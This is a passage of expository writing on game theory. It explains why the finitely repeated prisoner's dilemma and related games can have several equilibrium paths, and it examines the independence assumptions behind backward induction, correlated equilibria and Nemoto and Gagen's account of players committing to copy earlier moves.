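Both proofs assume that a player can change one move and leave the earlier ones alone. *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Lindgren and Verendel, 2013) shows that without this freedom, there can be more than one equilibrium path. Suppose that players in a ten-round dilemma can only defect throughout, cooperate for five rounds and then defect, or cooperate for all ten. The two cooperative strategies also switch to defection for good once the other player defects. Each of the three strategies is an equilibrium when both players choose it. Full cooperation is an equilibrium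 because no available strategy cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth. The best way to exploit a full cooperator is to defect from round six, which gives 17 instead of 20 with the payoffs used here.

Lindgren and Verendel also give a reason to care about strategies that differ only off the path. Their "Followers" defect in round one but then cooperate for a while if the other player opened by cooperating. A Follower and a constant defector can be in equilibrium among the strategies in their model, and both defect throughout. When strategies in a population change slightly at random, Followers can spread because they earn as much against a constant defector as another constant defector would. Players who open with two rounds of cooperation then start to do well, and for a wide range of payoffs the population cycles between strategies instead of settling on defection.

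### A second path in the chain-store game

Selten's chain-store game has more than one Nash path even with a single town. Under backward induction, the competitor enters and the store accepts, giving each a payoff of 2, and neither player faces a tie.

If the store plans to fight, the competitor would get 0 by entering, so it stays out and gets 1. The store gets 5 and never has to fight. Neither gains by switching alone, so "stay out" is also a Nash path. The store doesn't have to be certain to fight. If it would fight with probability *f*, entering gives the competitor 2(1 − *f*) on average, so the competitor is willing to stay out whenever *f* is at least 1/2.

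The proof for the dilemma fails here because a competitor who leaves the path by entering can end up with less than by staying out. The store's planned response to entry therefore affects which path the players take, even when nobody enters. With all 20 towns, the players can settle on either equilibrium in each town and ignore what happened in the others. This gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 Nash paths even without the store building a reputation, while backward induction leaves only one.

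A repeated dilemma can also have extra Nash paths if the players can hurt each other. For example, the stage game might include a third action, "punish", which always gives the player who chooses it −3 and gives an opponent who does not punish −2. Defecting is always better than punishing, so mutual defection is still the only stage equilibrium, and backward induction still yields defection in every round.

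With two rounds, there is a Nash equilibrium in which both players cooperate in round one and defect in round two, for a total of 3 each. Each plans to punish in round two if the other did not cooperate in round one. A player who defects early gets 3 in round one and at best −2 in round two, for a total of 1. The threat is empty because the punisher would do better to defect in round two, so this equilibrium is not subgame-perfect. When the stage game has only one equilibrium, backward induction therefore gives only one path, but other Nash equilibria can follow different paths.

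### Threats that players would carry out

Subgame perfection itself allows several paths if the players have more than one equilibrium to look forward to. Instead of "punish", add an action E to the dilemma. If both players choose E, each gets −1, and if only one does, each gets −2:

| | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: defect | Player 2: E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | −2, −2 |
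| **Player 1: defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | −2, −2 |
| **Player 1: E** | −2, −2 | −2, −2 | −1, −1 |

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium of one round. So is mutual E, because a player who switches while the other stays with E gets −2 instead of −1. In a two-round game, the players can therefore plan to cooperate in round one, then defect in round two if both cooperated and choose E if either did not. Defecting in round one raises a player's first payoff from 2 to 3 but lowers the second from 1 to −1, so the total falls from 3 to 2.

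Subgame perfection does not rule out this threat, because E is the best reply for a player who expects the other to choose E. With 100 rounds, the same threat supports 99 rounds of cooperation and one of defection, which gives each player a total of 199. Defecting in every round and choosing E in every round are also subgame-perfect, and they give each player totals of 100 and −100 respectively. Backward induction therefore cannot pick one path, even though the game has a known last round.

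The players might not actually choose E. After an early defection, both would gain 2 by agreeing to defect in the last round instead, and each would have reason to keep the agreement. If they foresee this, the threat of E no longer deters early defection. *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1993) studies equilibria that survive this kind of renegotiation. As the game gets longer, the average payoffs in these equilibria approach either a single point or a connected set of outcomes that the players cannot all improve on.

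### General conditions

Folk theorems describe how many outcomes repetition can support. Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved one for subgame-perfect equilibria in *Finitely Repeated Games*. If every player has at least two different equilibrium payoffs in the stage game, and the players' interests differ enough, a sufficiently long game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with average payoffs close to almost any target, provided the target is feasible and gives each player at least the minmax payoff.

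The proof divides the game into two phases. In the final phase, the players cycle through everyone's best stage equilibria unless someone has deviated, in which case they play that player's worst one. This phase has a fixed length, so it hardly affects the average payoff in a long game. Before it, the players have enough time to punish deviations as they would in an infinite game. The condition about interests is necessary because players who always receive the same payoff cannot be punished separately. Sorin describes a three-player game in which two players share payoffs and have a minmax payoff of 0, but average at least 1/2 in every subgame-perfect equilibrium.

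*Nash equilibria of finitely repeated games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1987) requires a weaker condition for ordinary Nash equilibria. As Sorin states the theorem, each player only needs a stage equilibrium that gives them more than their minmax payoff. The dilemma with "punish" meets this condition because mutual defection gives each player 1 and the minmax payoff is −2. The ordinary dilemma does not, because both payoffs are 1. *Finitely repeated games* (González-Díaz, 2006) later characterised the payoffs that Nash equilibria can approximate in finitely repeated games generally.

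Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, found the exact condition for the subgame-perfect result. The condition can hold even if some players have only one equilibrium payoff at the start. In Smith's three-player example, only Player 3 starts with two different equilibrium payoffs, 2 and 3. The threat of the lower payoff can make Player 3 accept an unattractive move shortly before the end. While Player 3 makes that move, the other two players face a different game, in which Player 2's equilibrium payoff is 1 instead of 2. The players can use this difference to threaten Player 2, and can then use Players 2 and 3 together to threaten Player 1. Player 2 has more than one possible subgame-perfect payoff only if the game lasts at least 5 rounds, and Player 1 only if it lasts at least 19.

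If such a chain reaches every player, the folk theorem holds, though the minimum payoff is higher where players have identical interests. Players whom no chain reaches get their only stage-equilibrium payoff in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, however long the game lasts. Demeze-Jouatsa (2018), in *A note on “Necessary and sufficient conditions for the perfect finite horizon folk theorem”*, showed that the strategies in Smith's proof can fail when players have identical interests, and proved the theorem another way. *A complete folk theorem for finitely repeated games* (Demeze-Jouatsa, 2020) then described the limiting set of pure-strategy subgame-perfect payoffs for any stage game.

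Smith also remarked that the same condition is necessary for the folk theorem about ordinary Nash equilibria. The dilemma with "punish" is a counterexample. It has only one stage equilibrium, so no chain can begin, yet its two-round version has a Nash equilibrium with a payoff of 3 instead of 2.

Folk theorems concern average payoffs in long games, and a game that doesn't satisfy one can still have subgame-perfect paths that depart from stage equilibrium. Yang and Rinard (2023), in *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games*, asked when two players can depart in this way, in any round of a game of any length. If each player gets the same payoff in every stage equilibrium, no departure is possible. If both players' payoffs vary across stage equilibria, a departure is possible unless every combination of moves is a stage equilibrium. If only one player's payoff varies,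 a departure requires a combination of moves in which that player could do better by switching while the other is already making a best reply.

In their simplest example, Player 2 always gets 1, while Player 1 gets 3 in one stage equilibrium and 1 in another. Player 1 accepts 2 in the first of two rounds, although 3 is available, because Player 2 would otherwise choose the move that gives Player 1 only 1 in the second. Such a departure from stage equilibrium may be possible only in longer games. In another of their examples, with suitable payoffs, none is possible in games of fewer than 50 rounds, but one is possible in any game of more than 101.

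These conditions assume that players see each other's earlier moves. *A folk theorem for finitely repeated games with public monitoring* (Hörner and Renault, 2023) discusses games in which players see only an imperfect signal of those moves. Two equilibrium payoffs for each player are then not enough for the folk theorem. But the paper also cites examples by Mailath, Matthews and Sekiguchi in which a finitely repeated game has further equilibria even though its stage game has only one. In these examples, a player's private record of past moves can affect later play in ways that the round-by-round argument does not cover.

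A game can have only one Nash equilibrium path without a known last round, even when players see everything. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) gives an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players can only defect in equilibrium. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets −3. The weight that players put on the next round relative to the current one falls over time towards 1/2. Late in the game, endless future cooperation is therefore worth only slightly more than 2 to each player, while defecting now gains 3. Cooperation cannot last at that stage, which undermines it in earlier rounds too. If the lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, defecting gains only 2, and players who are patient enough early on can cooperate.

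## Which choices are assumed to be independent?

Every Nash equilibrium of the repeated dilemma leads to constant defection because a player who was going to cooperate can defect instead without changing their earlier moves or their opponent's strategy. This reasoning treats several choices as independent of one another. Game theorists use "independent" for at least four assumptions, and someone who rejects one of them can still accept the rest.

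### Four kinds of independence

Statistical independence means that the players draw their strategies separately, so one player's draw carries no information about the other's. It fails when two drivers meet at a crossing every day and follow the same traffic light, because their moves are then strongly correlated. Even so, either driver could ignore the light without changing the other's plan, and neither learns anything from the other's move that they did not already know from the light.

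Functional independence means that a player can change the choice at any one history while keeping all other choices fixed. It fails for a player who must toss the same weighted coin at every move and can choose only its weight, because changing the chance of defecting in the last round changes it in every other round too. If everyone knows the weight, earlier tosses still give no information about later ones.

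Counterfactual independence means that if one player had chosen a different strategy, the other players' strategies would have been the same. Suppose Player 1 seals a plan to defect in an envelope, and a spy reports it to Player 2. Player 2 also plans to defect, but would have planned to cooperate if the envelope had contained a plan to cooperate. This violates counterfactual independence, even though Player 2 was free to ignore the spy and the plans are uncorrelated, since both are certain and known and there is nothing left to learn about either.

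The players' strategies are assumed to be independent, but their moves need not be. If Player 2 plays tit for tat, changing Player 1's first move changes Player 2's second move but not Player 2's strategy.

Epistemic independence means that seeing some choices does not change what a player believes about other choices. It may hold between different players' choices, or between one player's earlier and later moves. Suppose Player 2 is unsure whether Player 1 understands the game. If Player 1 cooperates in round one, Player 2 may then expect cooperation in round two, even though Player 1 is still free to defect and the players chose their strategies separately.

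### Mixed strategies and behaviour strategies

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, considered players who choose on their own and neither communicate nor form coalitions. A mixed strategy in Nash's sense assigns a probability to each of a player's complete plans. If Player 1 uses plan *a* with probability *s*(*a*) and Player 2 uses plan *b* with probability *t*(*b*), Player 1's expected payoff is the sum over all pairs of plans of

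*s*(*a*) × *t*(*b*) × *u*(*a*, *b*).

Multiplying the two probabilities assumes statistical independence between the players. Nash then defined an equilibrium as a point where each player's mixed strategy is best "if the strategies of the others are held fixed", which also assumes counterfactual independence.

Nash allowed any correlation among one player's own moves. A mixed strategy is a lottery over whole plans, so a player can toss one coin to decide whether to cooperate in every round or defect in every round.

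Maschler, Solan and Zamir, in *Behavior strategies and Kuhn's Theorem*, distinguish this kind of lottery from a behaviour strategy, in which the player randomises separately each time they move. Kuhn defined behaviour strategies in 1953 and suggested calling them "uncorrelated" or "locally randomized". Nemoto and Gagen (2004) quote the passage in *Cooperative equilibria in the finite iterated prisoner's dilemma*. Nash had already used such separate probabilities to solve a simplified three-person poker game. In his solution, the first player opens on a high card with probability 0.308.

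Kuhn proved that a player with perfect recall loses nothing by randomising separately. For every mixed strategy there is a behaviour strategy that gives each end point of the game the same probability, whatever the other players do. To find it, take a history *h* at which the player has to move, and consider only those plans in the lottery whose earlier moves allow the game to reach *h*. The probability of choosing move *m* at *h* is then

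(probability of plans that allow *h* and choose *m* there) ÷ (probability of plans that allow *h*).

If no plan in the lottery allows *h*, any choice there will do.

In a two-round game, the player who tosses one coin for the whole game cooperates twice half the time and defects twice half the time. The equivalent behaviour strategy, which is to cooperate with probability 1/2 in round one and repeat one's own move in round two, gives the same probabilities. Under this strategy, the two moves are perfectly correlated even though the player makes a separate choice at each history.

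The construction works because any two of a player's histories either lie on the same path or cannot both occur in one play of the game. If they lie on the same path, the player remembers the earlier move at the later history and can make the later probabilities depend on it. If they cannot both occur, a correlation between the moves made there has no effect on the result. For example, it makes no difference whether what I would do after your cooperation is correlated with what I would do after your defection.

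Without perfect recall, mixed and behavioural strategies are no longer equivalent. A player who forgets the first move cannot repeat it on purpose, and tossing a fair coin in each round makes all four combinations of moves equally likely. In the absent-minded driver problem, by contrast, randomising in advance is the more limited option. A lottery held before the journey can choose only between always exiting and always continuing, so its expected payoff is at most 1, while randomising at each exit can yield 4/3.

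Kuhn's theorem covers one player's randomisation at a time. In some games, two players still do worse by randomising independently of each other than by correlating their choices.

### Correlated equilibrium

In 1974 Robert Aumann proposed an equilibrium in which players can share a source of randomness. In a correlated equilibrium, a random device privately recommends a strategy to each player, and no player gains by disobeying. Let *p*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that the device recommends *a* to Player 1 and *b* to Player 2. For every recommendation *a* and every alternative *a*′, it must be true that

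Σ over *b* of *p*(*a*, *b*) × [*u*(*a*, *b*) − *u*(*a*′, *b*)] ≥ 0,

and the same must hold for Player 2. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which *p*(*a*, *b*) = *s*(*a*) × *t*(*b*).

One of Aumann's examples, which Gagen works through in detail, has these payoffs. (The names of the moves are added here.)

| | Player 2 yields | Player 2 fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
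| **Player 1 fights** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one player fights and the other yields. In the third, each player fights with probability 1/3 and gets an average payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67.

Suppose a referee rolls a three-sided die. On one result the referee tells only Player 1 to fight, on another only Player 2, and on the third neither. Each player hears only their own instruction.

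- A player who hears "fight" knows that the other will yield. Obeying gives 7 and disobeying gives 6.
- A player who hears "yield" knows that the other is equally likely to yield or fight. Obeying gives (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and disobeying gives (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5.

Both players obey, and each averages (7 + 6 + 2)/3 = 5. They could not achieve this by randomising separately, because if each sometimes fights, both sometimes fight at once, which the referee's lottery rules out.

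*Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn 2007) gives the full set of correlated equilibria for this game, and the highest payoff that both players can get in such an equilibrium is 5.25. To achieve it, the referee tells both players to yield half the time. The rest of the time, the referee tells one to fight and the other to yield, and each player is equally likely to be told to fight. If the referee told both to yield more often, a player who was told to yield would do better to fight.

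### A shared lottery in the repeated dilemma

In a single prisoner's dilemma, a shared lottery does not help the players cooperate. A player told to cooperate gains 1 by defecting, whatever the referee told the other player, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium, as Spohn notes.

The same is true of the path in the repeated dilemma, because the proof for Nash equilibria still works. Suppose the referee draws a pair of strategies for the whole game and tells each player their own. Let *t* be the last round in which anyone cooperates with positive probability, and suppose Player 1 has received a strategy that may lead to cooperation in that round. As in the original proof, Player 1 can obey before round *t* and defect from then on. This gains at least 1 whenever obeying would have led to cooperation in round *t*, and it never lowers Player 1's payoff, whichever strategy Player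 2 received. Player 1 therefore gains on average by disobeying, so both players must defect in every round of any correlated equilibrium. The result also holds if the referee gives the instructions round by round.

A similar argument works for the three-move centipede. If the game reached the last move, Player 1 would disobey any instruction to continue. Player 2 would then disobey any instruction to continue that might take effect, so Player 1 would stop on the first move.

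*On the Negative Result in Finitely Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* gives a related condition for games in which players see each other's moves imperfectly. The players' private signals about past moves can correlate their later moves, as a referee's private instructions would. The repeated game has only one equilibrium outcome if all correlated equilibria of the stage game give the same payoffs and each player's payoff is the lowest that the others can force on them using only moves that occur in the equilibrium. The dilemma meets this condition because mutual defection is its only correlated equilibrium and a defector can hold the other player to 1.

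The result for the repeated dilemma depends on players being able to disobey after hearing their instructions. Spohn's restatement of Aumann's definition prints a weaker inequality, although Spohn's solution of the game above fits the correct one. The weaker inequality only requires that obeying throughout be at least as good for each player as choosing a fixed strategy before hearing any instructions. Game theorists call an arrangement that satisfies it a coarse correlated equilibrium, and such an arrangement can sustain cooperation.

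Suppose the dilemma lasts four rounds and the referee tosses a fair coin. The referee tells both players to open by cooperating if it lands heads and by defecting if it lands tails. If their opening moves match, they cooperate in later rounds until someone defects, after which both defect for the rest of the game. If the opening moves differ, both defect in the remaining rounds. A player who obeys averages 1.5 in the first round and gets a total of 6 over the other three, which makes 7.5 overall.

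A player who opts out before the toss should defect in the first round, which earns 2 on average. Half the time this matches the other player's move, and the player can then earn 7 over the last three rounds by cooperating twice and defecting at the end. Otherwise those rounds earn 3. The average total is 2 + 5 = 7, so opting out brings no gain. But a player who hears the instruction could obey for three rounds and defect in the fourth, earning 8.5 on average. The arrangement is stable only if players cannot do that, which restricts functional independence.

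### One lottery for every move

In *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, Seven (2026) keeps the assumption that players randomise independently of one another but drops functional independence. Each player chooses one lottery and uses it at every history, with a fresh draw each time. In what Seven calls a simple Nash equilibrium, no player gains by switching to a different lottery that is also used at every history.

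In the three-move centipede, let *c* be the probability that Player 1 continues, which must be the same at both of Player 1's moves. If Player 2 always continues, Player 1's expected payoff is

2(1 − *c*) + 4*c*(1 − *c*) + 3*c*² = 2 + 2*c* − *c*².

This rises from 2 at *c* = 0 to 3 at *c* = 1, so Player 1 always continues. Player 2 then gets 5 by continuing and 3 by stopping, so Player 2 continues too. Player 1 would still prefer to stop at the last move, for a payoff of 4. But raising the chance of stopping there raises the chance of stopping at the start by the same amount, where the payoff is only 2.

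For the repeated dilemma, Seven uses the Grim strategy, which cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for good. Each player chooses a single probability of following Grim at every history, and otherwise does the opposite of what it prescribes. With the payoffs used here, always following Grim is an equilibrium for both players if the game has at least three rounds. In a three-round game, each player then gets 6, while a player who follows Grim with probability 0.9 against an opponent who always follows it gets about 5.95.

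A player who could change only the last move would get 7. The cooperation in Seven's model therefore comes entirely from the restriction on players' choices, which are statistically independent.

### What each step of backward induction needs

In the repeated dilemma, backward induction uses the other three assumptions at different points.

1. In the last round, the analyst compares defecting with cooperating after a given history. The player must be able to change this one move (functional independence), and the other player's strategy must stay the same (counterfactual independence). Defecting then gains 1 whatever the player believes about the other.
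2. The analyst next assigns each player 1 for the last round after every history. Players in round *N* − 1 must therefore expect defection in the last round even if one of them cooperates now. This requires functional independence between rounds, so that cooperation now does not force cooperation later. It also requires epistemic independence between a player's earlier and later moves.
3. The analyst repeats the comparison in each earlier round. The expectation of later defection must now survive a longer run of cooperation. Over 100 rounds, players must still expect defection in the last round after 99 rounds in which both cooperated.

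Dominance reasoning still requires counterfactual independence. If Player 2's last move would match Player 1's whichever move Player 1 chose, Player 1 would get 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Some philosophers think that players who reason alike should treat their choices as linked in this way.

The proof that every Nash path consists of defection assumes that the players are already in equilibrium, so each strategy is a best reply to the one the other player actually uses. It does not need epistemic independence. Backward induction is meant to derive those strategies from the players' rationality, so it must specify what they would believe after an unexpected move.

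Neither argument requires statistical independence. When the referee draws strategies in a shared lottery, the players may be unsure which were drawn, and the strategies may be correlated in any way, but a player still gains 1 by defecting in the last round.

### Does Nash's analysis discard information?

Nemoto and Gagen argue that Nash and Kuhn excluded correlated strategies without good reason. In their view, players who accept this restriction "must discard information" and are therefore not fully rational. They measure the information in a correlation as mutual information, which is zero when two variables are statistically independent.

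Nemoto and Gagen are right that Nash's definition leaves out lotteries shared between players. In Aumann's game, a shared lottery can give both players more than they get when each randomises separately. But a shared lottery does not produce cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and Nemoto and Gagen do not use one. In his later book, Gagen distinguishes their method from Aumann's because their players share no signals and alter only their private randomising devices.

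Nemoto and Gagen also consider a player who uses a single die to settle moves at different histories. Kuhn's theorem shows that this kind of correlation does not affect the result for a player with perfect recall. Behaviour strategies also allow a player's moves to depend on everything that player has seen. If Player 2 chooses the first move by tossing a fair coin and Player 1 plays tit for tat, Player 1's second move is perfectly correlated with Player 2's first. Their mutual information is one bit, the maximum for two binary choices. Nash's analysis allows tit for tat as an ordinary strategy, so players do not have to ignore any part of the history. Tit for tat fails to sustain cooperation to the end because a player who can change the last move will defect there.

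The claim therefore requires more than statistical correlation. Nemoto and Gagen write that players must treat correlations "as imposed constraints" before they optimise. In their calculations, a player who copies the opponent's previous move no longer has a choice in the later rounds, so the analyst removes those moves from the optimisation. This drops the assumption of functional independence. To obtain cooperation in the last round, Nemoto and Gagen need a rule that the player cannot break even when breaking it would increase the player's payoff.

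## What happens if players bind later moves to earlier ones?

Nemoto and Gagen let each player adopt rules that fix some later moves as functions of earlier ones, such as "copy the other player's previous move". The analyst substitutes these rules into the payoffs, which eliminates the fixed moves, and then looks for a Nash equilibrium in the remaining moves, which is a constrained equilibrium.

Let *a* stand for a choice of all the moves that Player 1's rules leave open, *b* for the same on Player 2's side, and *U*₁ and *U*₂ for the payoffs after the substitution. The pair (*a*, *b*) is a constrained equilibrium if

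*U*₁(*a*, *b*) ≥ *U*₁(*a*′, *b*) for every *a*′, and *U*₂(*a*, *b*) ≥ *U*₂(*a*, *b*′) for every *b*′.

Without rules that bind later moves to earlier ones, the definition of a stable path is Nash's. Such rules leave players fewer plans to compare, so an unstable path can become stable if the rules remove the plan that made it unstable.

### A game with two moves

Gagen illustrates the method with a short game. Player 1 chooses 0 or 1, and Player 2 sees the choice and then also picks 0 or 1. Player 1's payoff comes first:

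| | Player 2 replies 0 | Player 2 replies 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses 0** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 chooses 1** | 1, 4 | 4, 3 |

Under backward induction, Player 2 answers 0 with 1 and 1 with 0. Player 1 therefore gets a payoff of 2 by choosing 0 and 1 by choosing 1, so they choose 0 and each player gets 2. Every Nash equilibrium follows this path.

Now suppose that Player 2 has to copy Player 1. Player 1 can choose only between (3, 1) and (4, 3), and so chooses 1, which gives (4, 3). Both players do better than before, although Player 2 could have got 4 instead of 3 if free to choose after Player 1's move.

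Gagen also works out what happens when a rule fixes only one of Player 2's replies. Each reply can be fixed at 0, fixed at 1 or left free, which makes nine cases. The outcome is (4, 3) in the three cases where Player 2 must answer 1 with 1, (2, 2) in four others and (3, 1) in the remaining two.

In one of the three successful cases, Player 2 always plays 1. That move carries no information about Player 1's move, yet the result is the same as with perfect copying. Player 2 gains by being unable to answer 1 with 0, which counts against Nemoto and Gagen's explanation that players gain by using the information in correlated moves.

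### Copying in the repeated dilemma

With the payoffs used here, a player's total over *N* rounds of the prisoner's dilemma is 2*N*, plus 1 for each of their own defections, minus 2 for each of the other player's. This makes constrained equilibria easy to calculate.

In the first case, only Player 1 is a copier. Player 1 chooses the opening move freely but must then repeat Player 2's move from the previous round. Player 2 chooses freely in every round.

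- Player 2 is in the same position as a player facing tit for tat, and so cooperates until the last round and defects there.
- Player 1 gains 1 by defecting in the opening round. Player 2 could punish this only by defecting before the last round, which would cost Player 2 more than it gained.

With Player 1's move listed first, play runs (D, C), (C, C), ..., (C, C), (C, D). Each player exploits the other once and ends with a payoff of 2*N* − 1. Over 100 rounds that is 199, compared with 100 if both always defect.

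If both players are copiers, their opening moves determine the whole game. If both open with cooperation, they keep cooperating and get 2*N* each. If both open with defection, they keep defecting and get *N* each. If only one opens with defection, they take turns defecting. In a game with an even number of rounds, each then gets 1.5*N*, so cooperating in the first round is better whatever the other player does. Cooperating first is also better when the number of rounds is odd and above 3. With exactly three rounds, a player gets the same total from either opening move, and Nemoto and Gagen select mutual cooperation because it gives both players more. They therefore conclude that, for any *N* of at least 2, both copiers cooperate in every round, including the last.

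### Copying for part of the game

Nemoto and Gagen then consider players who copy for most of the game but are free in the last few rounds. Such players still choose their own opening move. In a ten-round game, the constrained equilibria give these payoffs:

| Final rounds in which Player 1 is free | Player 2 free in 0 | Player 2 free in 1 | Player 2 free in 2 | Player 2 free in 3 | Player 2 free in 4 |
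|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 20, 20 | 18, 21 | 18, 21 | 18, 21 | 18, 21 |
| **1** | 21, 18 | 19, 19 | 17, 20 | 17, 20 | 17, 20 |
| **2** | 21, 18 | 20, 17 | 18, 18 | 16, 19 | 16, 19 |
| **3** | 21, 18 | 20, 17 | 19, 16 | 17, 17 | 15, 18 |
| **4** | 21, 18 | 20, 17 | 19, 16 | 18, 15 | 16, 16 |

In these entries, a free player defects in the last round. If the other player is going to defect in the last *k* rounds, copying no longer deters defecting in the round before, so a player with enough freedom defects in the last *k* + 1 rounds. This is backward induction, but it stops where the rules determine the moves.

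Each rule can serve as a strategy in a new game, with the table giving the payoffs. Nemoto and Gagen call the Nash equilibria of this game global equilibria. Against an opponent who is free in the last *k* rounds, where *k* is at least 1, a player has two sensible options. Staying free for one round longer than the opponent gives 2*N* − *k* + 1, and copying to the end gives 2*N* − 2, so copying is at least as good when *k* is at least 3. The opponent cannot gain by switching either, because they already get 2*N* + 1, the most that anyone can get against a player who copies to the end.

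In the global equilibria, then, one player copies to the end and the other is free in at least the last three rounds and at most the last *N* − 2. They cooperate until the last round, where only the free player defects. The copier gets 2*N* − 2 and the free player 2*N* + 1, or 18 and 21 over ten rounds. (If the free player copies for only one or two rounds, the copier's opening moves are tied, and these payoffs require the copier to open with cooperation.)

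Mutual copying is not on this list because either copier would rather be free in the last round. Gagen also compares just two options, copying throughout and being free throughout. Copying is then better whatever the other player does, since it gives 2*N* instead of 2*N* − 1 against a copier and 2*N* − 1 instead of *N* against a free player. He concludes that players of unlimited rationality would both copy and so always cooperate, but this conclusion depends on leaving out rules that free a player only near the end.

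### Is it still the same game?

Nemoto and Gagen released their argument as a working paper, which appears to have drawn no published criticism. The ordinary definition of a Nash equilibrium still provides a simple test of their argument.

The cooperative paths are all constrained equilibria of the repeated dilemma, but none is a Nash equilibrium, because a copier who could choose the last move would gain 1 by defecting.

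On the standard reading, binding later moves to earlier ones changes the game. The moves available at each history are part of what defines a game, and a player who must copy an earlier move has only one available.

Gagen rejects this reading and defends his own by picturing the two-move game as a metal apparatus. Player 1 drops a ball down a channel marked 0 or 1, and Player 2 picks it up where it lands and drops it down one of two further channels. Before play starts, Player 2 rebuilds the apparatus so that the ball falls straight through, from 0 to 0 or from 1 to 1. Gagen says Player 2 has "freely chosen not to have a choice". Player 1 sees the change and chooses 1. If Player 1 protests that the rules have changed, Player 2 answers that every move is still in the game, but some have a probability of zero that later optimisation cannot alter.

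Gagen is right that Player 2 would want to do this, and that Player 1 would be foolish to ignore the welding. But ordinary backward induction leads to the same choices if the analyst includes the welding as a move. Player 2 first decides whether to weld, Player 1 looks at the apparatus, and then they play. Welding leads to (4, 3) and not welding leads to (2, 2), so Player 2 welds, and (4, 3) is the subgame-perfect outcome of this longer game. If Player 2 can't give a move any probability above zero, Player 2 does not have that move, so the game after welding differs from the original, in which Player 2 can still answer 1 with 0 and collect 4.

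Gagen also objects that nobody has proved players should use only the unconstrained analysis. But that analysis already includes copying as one of Player 2's four strategies, and the rule only removes the other three.

### What the other player has to see

The welding works because Player 1 sees it before choosing. Nemoto and Gagen's table likewise depends on players seeing each other's commitments before they choose. Consider the ten-round game in which Player 1 copies to the end and Player 2 is free in the last three rounds. If Player 1 secretly kept the last move free, Player 2 would still defect only in round ten, and Player 1 would get 19 instead of 18. In the table, Player 1 gets only 17 from this change, because Player 2 knows about it and starts defecting one round earlier.

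Gagen's players are not supposed to communicate, but a player who shows the other a binding rule before play has told them something.

In a later version of the story, Player 2 works behind a metal shield, and Player 1 hears sawing and hammering but can't see the result. Gagen suggests that Player 1 may still be able to deduce that Player 2 has welded the channels, because Player 2 gets 3 with copying and only 2 with the conventional apparatus. This comparison assumes that Player 1 will choose 1 if the channels are welded and 0 if they are not, although Player 1 can't tell whether they are. For any given move by Player 1, copying leaves Player 2 worse off by 1, with 1 instead of 2 if Player 1 chooses 0, and 3 instead of 4 if Player 1 chooses 1. Unless something other than observation links the two choices, Player 2 should make noise behind the shield but leave the channels unwelded, and Player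 1 should expect this and choose 0.

Welding can help Player 2 even if Player 1 might not observe it. Suppose that Player 1 sees behind the shield with probability *s*, and that Player 2 can only weld both channels or leave both alone. Welding raises Player 2's payoff from 2 to 3 if Player 1 sees behind the shield and lowers it by 1 otherwise, so it raises Player 2's expected payoff only if *s* is above 1/2.

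Observation is not enough if Player 2 can still change the plan. Even if Player 2 sincerely resolves to copy and Player 1 knows this, Player 2 can abandon the resolution once Player 1 has chosen 1 and get 4 instead of 3. Gagen mentions some arrangements that would prevent this, such as giving instructions to an agent who acts alone after Player 2 has left the room. These are physical or institutional facts about the situation, and a player does not create them just by adopting a different probability distribution.

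### Commitments made in public

Economists call this commitment and have studied it since the 1950s. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) traces the idea to Thomas Schelling, who observed that players can gain by limiting their own options. For example, a player might have an agent play for them under an irreversible instruction to use one particular strategy. The commitment can influence the other player only if that player learns of it before choosing and believes that it cannot be undone.

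Gagen's results have a different standing in different games because some commitments are threats and others are promises. In his one-town version of the chain-store game, a store that has bound itself to fight keeps the competitor out and never has to carry out the threat. "Stay out" is a Nash path even without the binding, as it is in Selten's version.

A promise to copy is different because it works only if the player keeps it. In the two-move game, Player 2 has to give up 1 unit of payoff after Player 1 has chosen 1, and in the repeated dilemma the copier has to give up 1 unit in the last round. If the player is not bound to copy, these paths are not Nash paths.

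*Unilateral commitment in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1998) makes binding an explicit part of the game. It adds an opening round in which both players can simultaneously make a public, enforceable commitment to a subset of their strategies, though neither has to. If the dilemma is then repeated enough times, there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which both players cooperate in every round.

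It may seem odd that players would agree to give up the last-round defection when each would like to be the only one to keep it. A simple example shows how they can deter each other. Suppose that each player publicly rules out all but three plans:

- cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for good;
- do the same, but defect in the last two rounds in any case;
- defect in every round.

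If both players follow the first plan, each gets 2*N*. A player gains nothing by defecting in the last two rounds, because that yields 3 + 1 instead of 2 + 2. If Player 1 instead rules out nothing, Player 1 would certainly defect in the last round, so Player 2 would prefer to defect in the last two, and Player 1 would respond by defecting in the last three. Player 1 would then get at most 2*N* − 1. Player 1 therefore does better by giving up some options than by keeping them all, provided that Player 2 can see which options Player 1 has kept.

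*Commitment games* (Renou, 2009) characterises in general what players can achieve when they restrict their strategies before playing. Such restrictions can lead to efficient outcomes in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, even though the game does not meet the condition in Benoit and Krishna's 1987 folk theorem.

### Commitments that respond to commitments

A player may also want to make a commitment that depends on what the other player commits to, but two such commitments can fail to determine a single outcome. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, and no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. The opposite problem arises if both players in a single prisoner's dilemma commit to matching each other's move, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with their commitments.

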